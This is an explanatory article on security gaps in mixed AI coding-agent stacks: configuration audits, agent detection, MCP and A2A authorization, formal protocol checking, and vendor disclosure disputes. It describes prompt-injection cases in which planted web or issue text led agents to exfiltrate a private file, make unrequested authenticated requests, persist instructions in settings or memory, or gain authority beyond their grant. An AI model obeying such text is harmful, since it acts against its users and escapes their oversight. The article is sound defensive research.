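Willison adds that sensible agents can no longer change their own settings. OpenAI's documentation describes one such protection, in which some environments keep .codex/ read-only in one of Codex's sandbox modes while the agent can write to the rest of the project. Protecting a mixed stack would require the same restriction on the files that every other agent loads, but a vendor doesn't know which other agents a customer has.

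A change to a file can also take effect quickly. Claude Code watches its settings files and applies most edits to the running session, including edits to approvals and hooks. A colleague who reviews changes when the developer submits them, perhaps a day later, would be too late to stop them from taking effect. Defenders could record changes as they happen, because Claude Code can run a hook of their choosing whenever it detects a change to a settings file.

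Files also outlast the session that produced them. An instruction planted in a web page normally affects an agent only while the page is in its context. If the agent copies the instruction into a memory, a skill or a settings file, later sessions can pick it up. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, points out that deleting the email that carried an instruction doesn't delete what an agent saved from it, and that replacing the model leaves a malicious skill in place.

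According to Matsuoka, persistence in agents' saved state has already occurred in real incidents. In the paper's full scenario, which is much worse, a dormant instruction reaches many agents and a later message triggers them to destroy data. Matsuoka found no public case of this up to early August 2026.

### What Red Hat found in public repositories

Kapner and colleagues at the software company Red Hat looked for risky configuration in public GitHub repositories. They kept 3,171 of 9,295 candidates. Of these, 2,660 were setups, which combine at least two kinds of component, such as skills and tool servers. The other 511 were collections of reusable skills. The median setup had six components, and the largest had 500.

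The researchers' scanner checked the files against fixed rules, and a second program checked the scanner's findings again. A language model judged cases that depended on context, and one of the researchers reviewed the classifications by hand. Three of the final categories concerned security:

| Finding | Setups | Share of the 2,660 |
|---|---|---|
| Tool-server package without a fixed version | 260 | 9.8% |
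| Skill that approves tools too broadly | 101 | 3.8% |
| Settings that approve commands too broadly | 67 | 2.5% |
| At least one of these | 409 | 15.4% |

The 260 unpinned declarations amount to 24.5 percent of the 1,063 setups that had any MCP configuration and so could have contained one. An unpinned declaration names a package without specifying a version. The program that starts the server may fetch the current version, though it sometimes uses a saved copy. Two developers with identical files can therefore run different code, and a new release can change what a server does without any change in the repository. Fixing the version solves this for the package itself, but its dependencies need a lockfile, which records the exact version of each one.

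Some of the overly broad approvals let an agent run any Python program. This may be reasonable on an isolated test machine but reckless on a laptop with cloud credentials, and the file doesn't show which kind of machine the approval is for. Kapner and colleagues therefore call their findings exposures and do not claim that anyone could exploit them.

The percentages describe these repositories, not developers in general. The search favored projects that advertise their agent configuration, and the researchers excluded 1,633 repositories that had only instruction files. They also couldn't see personal settings on developers' machines.

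### The 62 withdrawn findings

The study's most instructive result came from a mistake, in which its scanner classed a rule approving every use of the find command as permission to run anything. The scanner did this because find, which searches for files, also has an option that runs another program on each file it finds, so the classification seems right to someone who knows the command.

However, according to Claude Code's documentation, a wildcard approval for find doesn't automatically approve the forms of the command that run other programs or delete files. Kapner and colleagues withdrew 62 findings, 36 in settings and 26 in skills, after learning this from the documentation.

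The second program missed the error because the same team had written it with the same understanding of `find`. Across the full audit, it reproduced 8,435 of the 8,547 findings on which it reached a verdict. That agreement shows that both programs applied the rules consistently, but not that the rules describe Claude Code correctly. The researchers haven't tested every other permission pattern, so there may be more such exceptions.

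The withdrawal lowered the share of setups with a finding only slightly, from 18.9 to 18.3 percent. These figures count all six of the study's final categories, including missing descriptions and badly formatted skills. Review of individual cases lowered the share to 17.9 percent. The choice of rules had a much larger effect, as the scanner flagged 25.5 percent of setups when it used all 31 candidate rules. The overall rate from any such scanner therefore depends mostly on what its makers decided to count.

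Human judgment doesn't settle every case either. The researcher's verdicts matched the recorded labels in 93.3 percent of 743 cases, but in only 70.7 percent of the 157 cases that had gone to the language model. Statisticians correct such figures for lucky agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement to expect by chance. Here κ was 0.23, which puts *p*ₑ at about 0.62. The researcher and the model thus did only a little better than two reviewers who guessed in the same proportions.

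Some of the hard cases concern mixed stacks. The scanner flagged 71 repositories because their instruction files for different assistants didn't match. The model accepted only 29 as defects, since teams may have good reasons to instruct two agents differently. It also accepted 8 of the 22 flagged mismatches between tool-server lists.

### Why none of the six graph alerts held up

All six final categories can be checked one file at a time. Kapner and colleagues also tried something closer to assessing a whole stack. They graphed which components invoke which others and searched the graph for routes from a credential to the network, since such a route might let a secret leave the machine.

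The search flagged six repositories, but none contained the leak it was meant to find. In one, the scanner misclassified code that counts tokens, the units of text a language model processes, as code that reads an access token. The other five used a key as intended, with the service that had issued it.

The graph recorded only that one component could start another. To show a leak, the researchers would have needed evidence that the secret traveled along the link to somewhere it shouldn't be. SCAN-MCP came closer to this standard within single servers, because it required a dataflow link and the analysts ran live tests.

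Six failed alerts don't show that dangerous routes between components are rare, because nobody checked for missed routes in the repositories that the search passed over.

### Declared, documented and exercised permissions

Kapner and colleagues separate three kinds of evidence about a permission: that a file declares it, that the product's documentation gives the declaration a certain meaning, and that a real deployment uses it. Their scanner found the declarations, and their reading of the documentation informed how they interpreted them. They didn't measure whether real deployments use the permissions.

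The distinction matters for much more than find, as settings from both vendors show.

| Setting | What the declaration suggests | What the documentation says | What remains to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every find command in Claude Code | The agent may do anything find can do | No automatic approval for running other programs or deleting files | Whether the installed version behaves this way |
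| "bypassPermissions" in a Claude Code project file | The agent works without approval prompts | No effect since version 2.1.257 | Which version each developer has |
| "dontAsk" in Claude Code | The agent goes ahead without asking | Claude Code denies actions that would need approval | Whether a stronger setting overrides it |
| Cloud policy for Codex | Every session obeys the limits | Codex runs without the policy if it has no valid copy and can't fetch one | Whether the current session has the policy |

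A reviewer who reads only the declarations will overestimate the risk in the first three rows, where the wording sounds more permissive than the documented behavior, and underestimate it for the Codex policy, which sounds stricter than its documented behavior. A reviewer also can't assume that a setting documented for one product or version means the same thing in another. If an assessment doesn't record the versions it covered, a product update can make it wrong even when no one has edited a file.

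Running the product is the surest way to learn what a permission does, but each test covers only one version on one machine. A sensible compromise for a large organization is to scan declarations everywhere, interpret them separately for each product and version, and reserve live tests for the settings that would do the most damage if the documentation were wrong.

### Finding out which agents are there

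All of this requires a list of the agents in use, which many organizations don't have. Canale and Soulis cite a vendor's measurements of nearly 10,000 developer environments, in which 43 percent of developers ran two or more AI coding environments and 50.8 percent had at least one MCP server. Some of those servers were missing from the central inventory. The vendor's sample may not be typical, but these figures were measured on developers' machines, whereas most estimates of mixed stacks come from surveys.

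The obvious ways to find agents each miss something. A list of installed software includes Cursor but not a short script that someone wrote to call a model and run commands. Network monitoring may show a connection to an AI service without showing which program made it. Watching for suspicious behavior runs into another difficulty, which Canale and Soulis set out formally. They describe a running program *p* by two sets of features,

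*x*(*p*) = (β(*p*), ι(*p*)),

where β(*p*) is its behavior, such as the commands it starts and the connections it opens, and ι(*p*) is identity, meaning which software it is and which services it contacts. Now take an agent *a* and an ordinary automation script *b* that behaves in exactly the same way, so that β(*a*) = β(*b*). Any detector *f* that looks only at behavior must give the same answer for both, *f*(*a*) = *f*(*b*). It will either miss the agent or wrongly flag the script.

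Many developer tools behave much like agents. Installing a package, for example, also involves contacting a remote service and running commands. The behavior rarely matches exactly, and Canale and Soulis accept that a subtler detector might use the timing of a model's responses to tell an agent from other software.

Their own program for Windows, Agent Detector, combines both kinds of evidence. It looks for processes that connect to a known AI service and also run commands, then adds evidence from installed software, configuration and records of past activity. It recognizes 39 tools and has 184 entries for AI services. To protect privacy, it never reads prompts or conversations.

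Canale and Soulis tested Agent Detector on one workstation with 12 synthetic agents, three other AI components and nine harmless workloads, and ran everything five times. Two simple behavioral rules flagged every harmless workload. Agent Detector flagged none of them and found every agent in most runs. The test is too small to establish how often the program would be wrong across a company, but it shows where each kind of evidence fails.

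Timing causes many of the misses. Some AI services share network addresses with unrelated websites, and Agent Detector can identify a connection to one of these services only during the one to five minutes that Windows caches the name it looked up. The program normally scans once an hour. In the tests, scans detected an intermittently active agent about one time in three and missed very short-lived agents entirely. They also missed agents inside WSL 2, the Linux environment that many developers use on Windows. The program cannot detect agents that run entirely in the cloud, because they leave no trace on the laptop.

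Continuous monitoring would catch more of the short-lived agents, but it produces far more data and doesn't show configuration. Microsoft's Defender can also discover agents on a machine if they are on its fixed list of products.

Agent Detector has a more basic limitation with shared repositories, because it reads tool-server declarations in the user's home folder but not those inside projects. On a Windows laptop with the editor and terminal agents from the earlier example, it would probably find both agents if they were well-known products, but it wouldn't read the two repository files that connect them.

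## What goes wrong when a request crosses from one protocol to another?

In the earlier example, only shared files connected the editor agent and the terminal agent. Connections through MCP or A2A can involve logins, access tokens and consent screens, but each of these protects only a single connection. Much of what one connection establishes about a request is missing at the next.

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to read the newest bug report about failed payments and fix the problem if it can do so safely. This request leads to four connections between programs. The agent's host fetches the report through the issue tracker's MCP server, which gets it from the tracker's web service. The host then uses A2A to delegate the repair to an operations agent, which restarts the payment system through its own MCP server.

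### From the host to the MCP server

MCP's authorization rules build on OAuth, a standard that lets a program act for a user without knowing the user's password. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the current version, from July 2026. Authorization remains optional, and local servers take credentials from their environment instead. For a network server that follows the rules, the process goes roughly like this:

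1. The host's client sends a request without a token. The server refuses it and points the client to the authorization server that issues its tokens.
2. The client opens a browser window, where the developer approves a list of scopes. A scope is a label for a kind of access, such as "files:read".
3. The authorization server issues a token for that MCP server, and the client attaches it to every later request.
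4. The MCP server checks that the token was meant for it and, as the Agentic AI Foundation explains, enforces the scopes and any policy of its own.

Each server must reject tokens meant for others, so a token leaked from one server is useless at another. Within a server, however, MCP doesn't require a separate permission for each tool. The server's developer decides how finely to divide access, and one scope may cover reading, editing and closing issues. If the server's first refusal doesn't specify any scopes, the client is supposed to request every scope on the server's published list. That list should be minimal, but MCP's *Security Best Practices* lists publishing all possible scopes as a common mistake.

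Scopes also tend to accumulate. If a client holds the set *S* and the server demands the further set *C* for some operation, the client should request

*S* ∪ *C*,

so that it doesn't lose access it still needs. The flow has no matching step that removes scopes when a task is finished. A developer who once let the agent close an issue may therefore still be granting that access weeks later, when the agent only has to read one.

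### Access that outlasts the work

*Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem under MCP's November 2025 rules. Its system, AgentThread, searches protocol rules for unsafe sequences of events. It found one, requiring no attacker, in which a session opened and closed but nothing revoked its credential.

Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) says the July 2026 revision removed protocol-level sessions, so the finding no longer applies as originally stated. The underlying problem remains because the core protocol now has no session whose end could trigger revocation. Stacks may also contain both versions of the protocol for some time. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) says support was still rolling out across Claude products on the day of release.

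The authorization server determines how long access lasts. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) recommends short-lived tokens but doesn't require them. The authorization server may also issue a refresh token, which the client can exchange for new access tokens without asking the developer again. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) points out that agents may continue working long after the user's first interaction, which makes refresh tokens useful. But a refresh token can also keep access open after a short task has finished.

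### From the server to the service behind it

The issue tracker's MCP server isn't allowed to pass the host's token on to the tracker's web service. It has to use a separate token, which prevents the service from treating one program as another. But that token may identify only the MCP server. Some MCP servers use the same fixed client identity for every request they forward, so the service's log wouldn't show whether a request began in Claude Code or Cursor.

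Investigators could match that log with the MCP server's own. The July revision documents a convention for attaching a shared trace identifier to requests, which would help. A trace can show that two calls belonged to the same piece of work, but not that a sentence in the bug report caused the second call.

The bug report comes back to the host as text, and neither token contains the identity of the person who wrote it. An attacker may have written the report even if the tracker's server is genuine.

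### From one agent to another

The operations agent publishes an Agent Card, which describes its skills and can list the scopes each one needs, but an A2A request has no field for naming a skill. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from a project that develops identity software for agents, explains that the receiving agent has to infer the operation from free text. A rule that lets the host request logs but not restarts therefore can't be checked until the agent has interpreted the message.

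The host also has little information about how the other agent will do the work. The A2A specification calls this "opaque execution", meaning that agents can work together without sharing their plans or tools. That makes sense when the agents belong to different companies, but the host may be unable to tell which credentials the operations agent will use.

A2A 1.0, released in March 2026, lets an agent pause a task to ask for authorization. If the operations agent isn't allowed to restart the payment system, it can send a request for approval back through the host to the developer. But A2A doesn't define what an approval covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it. According to AGNTCY, the current draft forbids agents from assuming that a credential obtained this way covers later messages in the same task, unless the software, the credential's issuer or an extension provides for it. A developer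 who clicks "approve" might therefore be allowing one restart or any number, depending on the software.

In their review of standards in *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) found that OAuth handles a single delegation well but has no method for longer chains. They argue that each agent in a chain should receive no more authority than the one before it had. Many organizations lack the agent identities they would need to enforce this. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures in which only 21.9 percent treat agents as independent identities and 45.6 percent run them on shared keys.

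The table shows what typically reaches each program in the payments example.

| Connection | Identity | Consent | Scope | Log record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host to the tracker's MCP server | The developer and the client, through the token | Approval of scopes, but not of this task | Whatever scopes the server defines | Tool calls, but not the developer's request |
| MCP server to the tracker's web service | The MCP server, and possibly not the host | Earlier approval of the server's access | Those of a separate token | Calls from the MCP server |
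| Host to the operations agent | The host, and the developer only if the credential includes them | Nothing that A2A defines | Free text without a named operation | The task and its messages, but not the earlier MCP calls |
| Operations agent to its own MCP server | The operations agent, or a shared key | Whatever its software accepts as approval | Those of the operations agent's credential | The restart, but not the bug report that led to it |

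AGNTCY proposes a signed authorization that would bind together the developer, both agents, the task, the permitted action and an expiry time. No such standard exists yet, and AGNTCY's own service doesn't issue these authorizations. The service currently checks tool names on each call, which works for MCP because MCP requests contain the name. *Agent-to-Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and Rosomakho, 2026) proposes extending existing standards instead of inventing a new protocol, but it is also a draft.

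### Two servers and one web page

A request can go wrong even when every call is valid. *Prompt Injection Meets MCP* (2025), from the security company Snyk, describes a test of an agent with two MCP servers, one for fetching web pages and one for converting web pages or local files to Markdown, a simple text format. Snyk's researchers asked the agent to fetch a page that contained hidden instructions. The agent then did two things the researchers hadn't asked for: it used the conversion server to read a private file and the fetching server to send the file's contents to an outside address.

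Zheng and colleagues use the case to argue that servers which work correctly can still fail in combination. The case is an imperfect illustration, because Snyk also reported the conversion server's failure to check file paths as a vulnerability. The maintainer accepted Snyk's fix in May 2025, the day after Snyk disclosed the problem. But the fix only limits which files the server can read. If a developer has deliberately given the server access to a folder of confidential notes, the same sequence could still send those notes out.

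The agent in Snyk's test ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model that is now old. In a separate test, the company Pluto Security had Claude Desktop inspect a GitHub issue through a web-scraping service's official MCP server. In all eight trials, text in the issue led the agent to make a second, authenticated request that the user hadn't asked for. Pluto Security used the same planted text each time and found that the attack's reliability varied with the model and the prompt, so eight out of eight is not a general success rate.

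### How AgentThread tests protocol rules

Zheng and colleagues built AgentThread to find such failures systematically. It uses TLA+, a language for describing a system as a set of variables and the steps that can change them. A program called TLC then tries the possible sequences of steps, up to a chosen limit. If *R* is the set of states the system can reach and *I* is a safety rule, TLC looks for

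*s* ∈ *R* such that *I*(*s*) is false.

The sequence of steps leading to *s* is a counterexample, which shows exactly how the rule can fail. To get from a protocol's documents to a test of real software, AgentThread works as follows:

1. The researchers collect the specification, its data formats and the software development kits (SDKs).
2. Software extracts each relevant clause, along with whom it binds and whether it is a "must", a "should" or a "may". A validator rejects any clause whose source passage isn't in the document.
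3. The researchers and the software turn the clauses into records of who can act, under what conditions and with what result.
4. A compiler converts these records into TLA+. If a clause is ambiguous, the model includes every reading.
5. TLC checks each safety rule separately, so that one failure doesn't hide another.
6. A hand-written adapter translates the counterexample into calls to the real software and checks whether the rule fails there too. If there is nothing to run, the researchers look in the source code for the missing safeguard.

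The researchers based the safety rules partly on their own view of what a protocol should guarantee, so they call a failure a violation only if a "must" in the specification forbids it. Breaking a "should" counts as a recommendation gap, and breaking a rule that has no basis in the documents counts as a design gap.

### Results for single protocols

AgentThread used 11 checks to assess five protocols: MCP, A2A, the Agent Client Protocol, the Agent Communication Protocol and the Agent Network Protocol (ANP), which lets agents find and identify each other across open networks. Of the 55 combinations of check and protocol, 35 produced specification-level findings, 10 passed, and the other 10 didn't apply or weren't checked.

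All 10 passes were on checks of message formats, sessions, identity or the verification of an agent's capabilities. A2A passed four of these checks and ANP three. No protocol passed a check on consent, audit records or credential management. The protocols did much better on older network security concerns than on newer ones about what an agent does with the messages it receives.

Eighty implementation tests, some running software and others inspecting code, supported the findings. In one clear violation, MCP's specification required servers to sanitize tool output, but the SDK passed five planted instructions through unchanged, and three official example servers did the same with all 11 patterns tested on them. These results show that the text would reach a model, but not that the model would obey it. In another case, the software was safer than the specification because MCP's HTTP layer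 made up for a weakness in the specified session handling.

Zheng and colleagues count 12 of the 35 findings as confirmed in software. That number is less certain than the total, because their two results tables differ on which findings they confirmed for ANP and the Agent Client Protocol. They also tested version 0.3.25 of A2A's SDK, which predates support for the new approval pause. However, A2A 1.0 still does not define the limits of delegated authority.

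The finding they consider most severe directly affects coding agents. The Agent Client Protocol lets an agent write files through an editor but doesn't limit where, and it makes asking permission optional. An editor can add its own limits, but a developer can't tell from the protocol whether it has.

### MCP and A2A together

AgentThread models two protocols at once by combining the steps from each and adding the actions of the bridge between them. For MCP and A2A, the main bridge action turns the output of an MCP tool into the input of an A2A task. Each bridge has a fixed list of rights, such as writing to the agent's context, so a counterexample shows which right made the failure possible.

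One safety rule is that delegation must not create authority. If *G*(*x*) is what agent *x* was originally granted and *A*(*x*) is what it can do now, then for every agent

*A*(*x*) ⊆ *G*(*x*).

TLC found a sequence that breaks this rule. An MCP tool returns text that nobody has sanitized, and the bridge carries it into A2A. Under its influence, the bridge gives another agent more authority than that agent's original grant. In the payments example, the operations agent might start with

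*G*(ops) = {read logs}

and end with

*A*(ops) = {read logs, restart payments},

because of a sentence in a stranger's bug report. The bridge lies outside what either protocol logs, so there is also no complete record of how this happened.

Both weaknesses had already appeared in the single-protocol checks. MCP's software let planted text through, and A2A didn't limit how far an agent could pass authority on. In the TLC check of A2A alone, exploiting its weakness required a hostile agent, but outside text was enough once the protocols were connected. A firm limit on delegation would block this particular route even if every attempt to sanitize the text failed.

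The case exists only in the model. Zheng and colleagues didn't replay it against real software, because they had no production bridge between the two protocols to test.

### What failed and what held

The researchers built eight combined models with 43 security obligations, which are safety rules for the connection between two protocols. The model checker TLC found counterexamples to 30 of them.

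| Combination | Obligations | Failed | Implementation tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP and A2A | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| Two MCP servers in a chain | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| MCP and Agent Client Protocol | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| A2A and Agent Communication Protocol | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| MCP and Agent Communication Protocol | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Two A2A systems | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| ANP and MCP | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| ANP and A2A | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 30 | 9 |

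Twenty-one of the 30 failures are in protocol combinations without any implementation tests. Even for MCP and the Agent Client Protocol, the pair closest to an ordinary coding set-up, four of the five tests were only code inspections. The fifth ran the software and confirmed that planted text could get through.

Thirteen of the 43 obligations held, including at least one in every combination. Thirty-one of the 43 concern possible attack paths, and the other 12 require the bridge itself to behave properly, for instance by not inventing credentials or hiding records of delegation. Zheng and colleagues don't identify the 13 that held, so the number of attack-path obligations that failed could be anywhere from 18 to 30. Another 40 checks, which all passed, tested whether the models were well formed, and the researchers rightly left them out of the total.

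The failures are also stronger evidence than the passes, because TLC searched only sequences of up to 12 operations, with a handful of agents, sessions and messages. A counterexample found within those limits also applies to a larger system with the same rules, but an obligation that held might still fail in a longer sequence.

### Three recurring failures

Hidden intermediaries caused problems in several combinations. An MCP server can call a second MCP server, and an A2A agent can delegate to other agents. The developer sees and approves only one server or agent, but data and credentials may pass through others. Each endpoint can check its immediate neighbor but not the whole route.

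Other failures arose in the models that joined the Agent Communication Protocol to MCP and to A2A, because the two protocols in each model had different rules for consent or delegation. For example, one might treat an approval as covering a single call, and the other as covering a whole task. The bridge has to translate between them, and whoever wrote it may have decided how much an approval covers without the developer knowing.

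The two ANP models show why better identity checks don't solve these problems. ANP agents prove their identity cryptographically, and ANP had the strongest built-in protections of the five protocols. But a verified agent can still delegate more authority than it received, or pass on planted text that encryption may then hide from anyone monitoring the connection. AGNTCY describes a similar limit of its own signed agent credentials, which establish where an agent came from but not whether to trust their issuer.

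Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* that MCP doesn't require hosts to verify which provider a tool belongs to. A host connected to several servers may therefore run a tool from the wrong one, depending on how it chooses between them.

### From pairs to a whole request

AgentThread examined only pairs of protocols, because adding a third would have greatly increased the number of states to search and made it harder to tell which bridge had caused a failure. Real requests often pass through longer chains. The payments example goes from MCP to A2A and back to MCP, and each stage may involve a different company's software. A chain can be unsafe even if every pair in it passed, and a problem found in one pair may well be present in the longer chain unless another component blocks it.

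The study doesn't estimate how common these failures are either. The 30 out of 43 is a share of the rules the researchers chose to test, not of the stacks developers run. Many of the counterexamples would not apply to a host that asks for approval before every delegation or keeps untrusted text away from its privileged tools. To determine whether they apply to a particular host, an assessor would have to examine the bridge, including any custom code a team wrote to connect its agents.

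## Who is responsible for a flaw that no single product contains?

A researcher who finds a security flaw usually reports it to the product's maker, shows that it can be exploited and gives the maker time to fix it before publishing. This process assumes that the product has a defect its maker can repair. In the payments example, each vendor could reply that its product had worked as designed.

Zheng and colleagues explain why such reports fare badly. Security programs require a reproducible demonstration, evidence of harm and a practical remedy. A path through several products is hard to reproduce because it has many steps and depends on what each component has already stored. A practical remedy is even harder to provide. In Snyk's test, neither the host nor either of the two servers was responsible for the rule that would have stopped the theft, which is that text from a web page must not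 authorize reading a private file and sending it out.

Public records of vulnerabilities also divide the problem by product. Security researcher Ari Marzouk found a class of weakness called IDEsaster, in which AI agents misuse ordinary features of the code editors they run in. According to BeyondMachines, his investigation found more than 30 vulnerabilities in over ten products and led to 24 CVEs, the public identifiers that customers use to track flaws. Someone following those identifiers would see 24 separate problems rather than a single class of weakness.

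### Thirty-five responsibility records

AgentThread tested protocol rules and also recorded who was supposed to enforce them. Each record links a security control to the relevant passage in the specification, the party the passage makes responsible and any enforcement the researchers found in the SDK. There are 35 records: 14 for MCP, nine for A2A, seven for the Agent Client Protocol and five for ANP. Zheng and colleagues left out the Agent Communication Protocol because the project is archived.

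In 18 of the 32 gaps counted, the specification made someone responsible but the SDK had no mechanism for carrying out that responsibility. MCP's unenforced rule on sanitizing tool output fits this pattern. Other gaps arose because nobody was responsible or because several parties shared responsibility. Apart from basic checks on message formats and sessions, the only control with both a responsible party and working enforcement was ANP's verification of an agent's identity.

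Responsibility for the bridge fell outside every protocol in chained MCP servers, in programs that coordinate A2A agents, and in MCP tools used by agents that connect through the Agent Client Protocol. The composition failures in the previous section occurred in the same places.

The records describe specifications and SDKs, so they don't show how many finished products have the same gaps. A host can enforce a rule that its SDK doesn't.

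### The dispute over MCP's local transport

In April 2026, a protocol's designer and a security company publicly disagreed about who should fill such a gap. A host starts a local MCP server by running a command from its configuration, then exchanges messages with the server through standard input and output (STDIO). If the host lets an outsider supply part of that command, the outsider may be able to run programs on the machine.

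OX Security's *Arbitrary Command Execution (RCE) on any system running a vulnerable Anthropic MCP* called the flaw a critical, systemic vulnerability and estimated that up to 200,000 servers were exposed. OX had repeatedly asked Anthropic to fix the protocol itself. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic declined and called the behavior "expected". According to Claw Times, Anthropic also said developers were responsible for checking the input.

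The best argument for Anthropic's position is that this transport exists to start programs. The SDK receives a command as text, which doesn't show whether the developer or a stranger wrote it, but the host's makers can know. Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE* summarizes a related argument from the security company ARMO, that the transport is no more dangerous than the ordinary commands developers use to download code and install packages. ARMO concludes that teams should vet MCP servers as they vet other outside software.

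OX's best argument is that many developers made the same mistake when they had that responsibility. Its researchers found the same kind of weakness in LangFlow, Flowise, LiteLLM, Cursor, Windsurf and other products, and they got around protections that some developers had added. A safer default in the shared SDK could therefore prevent more harm than another warning to developers. The Cloud Security Alliance's AI safety group also considered the flaw systemic.

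flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* lists four changes that OX proposed:

1. Hosts would start servers only from a manifest, a file that declares what to run.
2. The SDK would block high-risk programs by default.
3. Developers would have to set a "dangerous mode" flag before using commands with changeable arguments.
4. Marketplaces would require manifests signed by developers whose identity they had verified.

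The second change would probably help least. Like the command filter that Zha and colleagues defeated, it checks a command's text, and MCP servers are often started with general-purpose programs that can run almost any code. The flag looks more useful because it would make developers notice that outside input might reach the command. Anthropic's argument explains why an SDK can't solve the problem alone, but it is a weaker defense of letting the SDK run any command by default.

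Because the protocol was not changed, the makers of products built on it had to address the flaw themselves. Zheng and colleagues note that downstream systems needed their own mitigations after researchers demonstrated concrete attacks. Claw Times reports more than 30 disclosures by OX and more than ten CVEs rated high or critical. A developer using several affected products had to follow each one's fixes separately.

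Anthropic had donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025, so the foundation oversaw the protocol by the time of the dispute. OX was still seeking the fix from Anthropic.

### Plugin4Shell: one mistake in four products

Plugin4Shell should have been easier to handle, because each affected product contained the flaw and its vendor could fix it without the others. A coding-agent plugin bundles skills, tools and other add-ons, and a marketplace can pin it to one reviewed version of its code. The pin is supposed to make the agent install that version even if the plugin's repository later changes.

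AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, published on September 17, 2026, reported that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI requested the pinned version of a plugin without checking that they had received it. Whoever controlled the plugin's repository could make the agent install different code while the pin still appeared to work. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes the remedy as a single line of code that compares the fetched version with the pinned one and stops if they differ.

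AIR calls the attack "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to do anything at the time, but the victim must use the plugin and the attacker must control its repository. Such control is realistic, as AIR had earlier described the hijacking of 925 skills through their repositories, which affected 134,000 agents. AIR also sells its own marketplace, so it has a commercial interest in the weaknesses of open ones.

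The vendors learned of the flaw in June. The table combines AIR's timeline with the September 27 checks from Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026).

| Agent | Response | Date | What customers could read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179 | Released June 16, confirmed to AIR June 17 | Release notes that don't mention the fix |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0 | AIR verified the fix August 12 | A changelog entry about verifying plugin versions |
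| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported | Still none found September 27 | Documentation that describes pinned plugins as safe from later changes |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned | Google confirmed this August 4 | Google is retiring the product for most users |

It is unclear whether Microsoft has fixed Copilot since then. As of September 18, none of the four vendors had published a security advisory and the flaw had no CVE, so a company that relies on either to schedule its updates would have missed it. The release notes for Claude Code 2.1.179 mentioned connection drops and scrolling.

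Such uneven responses are not unusual. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) describes eight flaws in how seven coding agents handle Git's configuration. Four were still unpatched when the article appeared.

The security of a mixed stack depends most on the slowest vendor to release a fix. AIR points out that a plugin inherits the permissions of the person running the agent. A developer might update Claude Code and Codex on the day of each release but keep an affected plugin in an unpatched Copilot. That plugin could then change files that the two patched agents load, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could prevent this by fixing its own plugin installer again.

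Marketplaces couldn't fully solve the problem either. According to AIR, they could block one form of the attack by accepting plugins only from certain code hosts, but this would exclude hosts that the agents officially support and wouldn't protect Gemini CLI.

### Who could own the assessment?

Four parties could take responsibility for assessing a whole stack, but none of them can both see all of it and change every part.

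| Party | What it can see | What it can change | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Its own code and reports from many customers | Defaults, loading rules and fixes in its product | Knowledge of a customer's other agents |
| Protocol body | The specification and official SDKs | What compliant products must do | Sight of custom bridges and local settings |
| Employer | Products, accounts and policies, if it keeps an inventory | Which products staff use, what their credentials allow and many locked settings | Access to vendors' code |
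| Developer | Their own files, tools and approvals | Their own configuration and choice of tools | A practical way to follow everything a plugin calls |

Vendors are clearly responsible for their default configurations. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* reports on researchers who tested Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex in the vendors' own GitHub repositories. The vendors had shipped similar defaults, so customers who adopted them for automated work could be exposed in the same way. A vendor can correct such a default for everyone, although Anthropic needed several patches during the disclosure process. Vendors could also test their agents alongside the most popular competing products, though not in every combination.

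A protocol body can set one rule for many vendors. On August 6, 2026, GitHub, AWS, Microsoft, OpenAI, Vercel and Cursor's maker Anysphere published a common plugin format, and Google joined as a core maintainer the same day. GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026) says developers can build a plugin once for all compatible agents and that no single vendor governs the standard. The standard's maintainers could require every compatible agent to verify a pinned version after fetching it, which would prevent another Plugin4Shell in products that followed the rule. The common format makes such a rule more important, because one compromised plugin can now reach several vendors' agents.

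Individual developers know how they work but often can't see everything their tools rely on. Red Hat (2026) explains that trust in a Claude Code plugin passes along a chain in which a skill invokes a command, which calls a script, which reaches an MCP server. To check the plugin properly, a developer would have to read all of those parts and reread them after each update.

Within an organization, this leaves the employer as the party most plausibly responsible. It can find out which products share a repository, remove one of them or give an agent a credential with fewer permissions, without waiting for a vendor to accept that its product has a bug. But it depends on vendors to document what their agents load and to announce security fixes plainly. Freelancers and small open-source projects have no security team, so limiting how many agents can access the same files may be more realistic for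 them than a full assessment.

### What official guidance covers

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software weaknesses, already treats connected agents as a risk. Its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, released in December 2025, includes insecure communication between agents, supply-chain weaknesses and cascading failures, in which a fault in one component spreads to others. A team can use these categories as a checklist, but it still has to work out which of its own products can affect one another.

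The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in the same month that developers may never eliminate prompt injection, and advised them to limit what a system can do if an attack succeeds. This advice works best when one party designs the whole system, but no single vendor designs a combination such as the editor agent and the terminal agent.

Snyk recommends treating MCP servers as untrusted outside code, testing them for familiar bugs and isolating them. Zheng and colleagues agree but point out that this advice doesn't cover failures that arise only when individually secure servers are combined.

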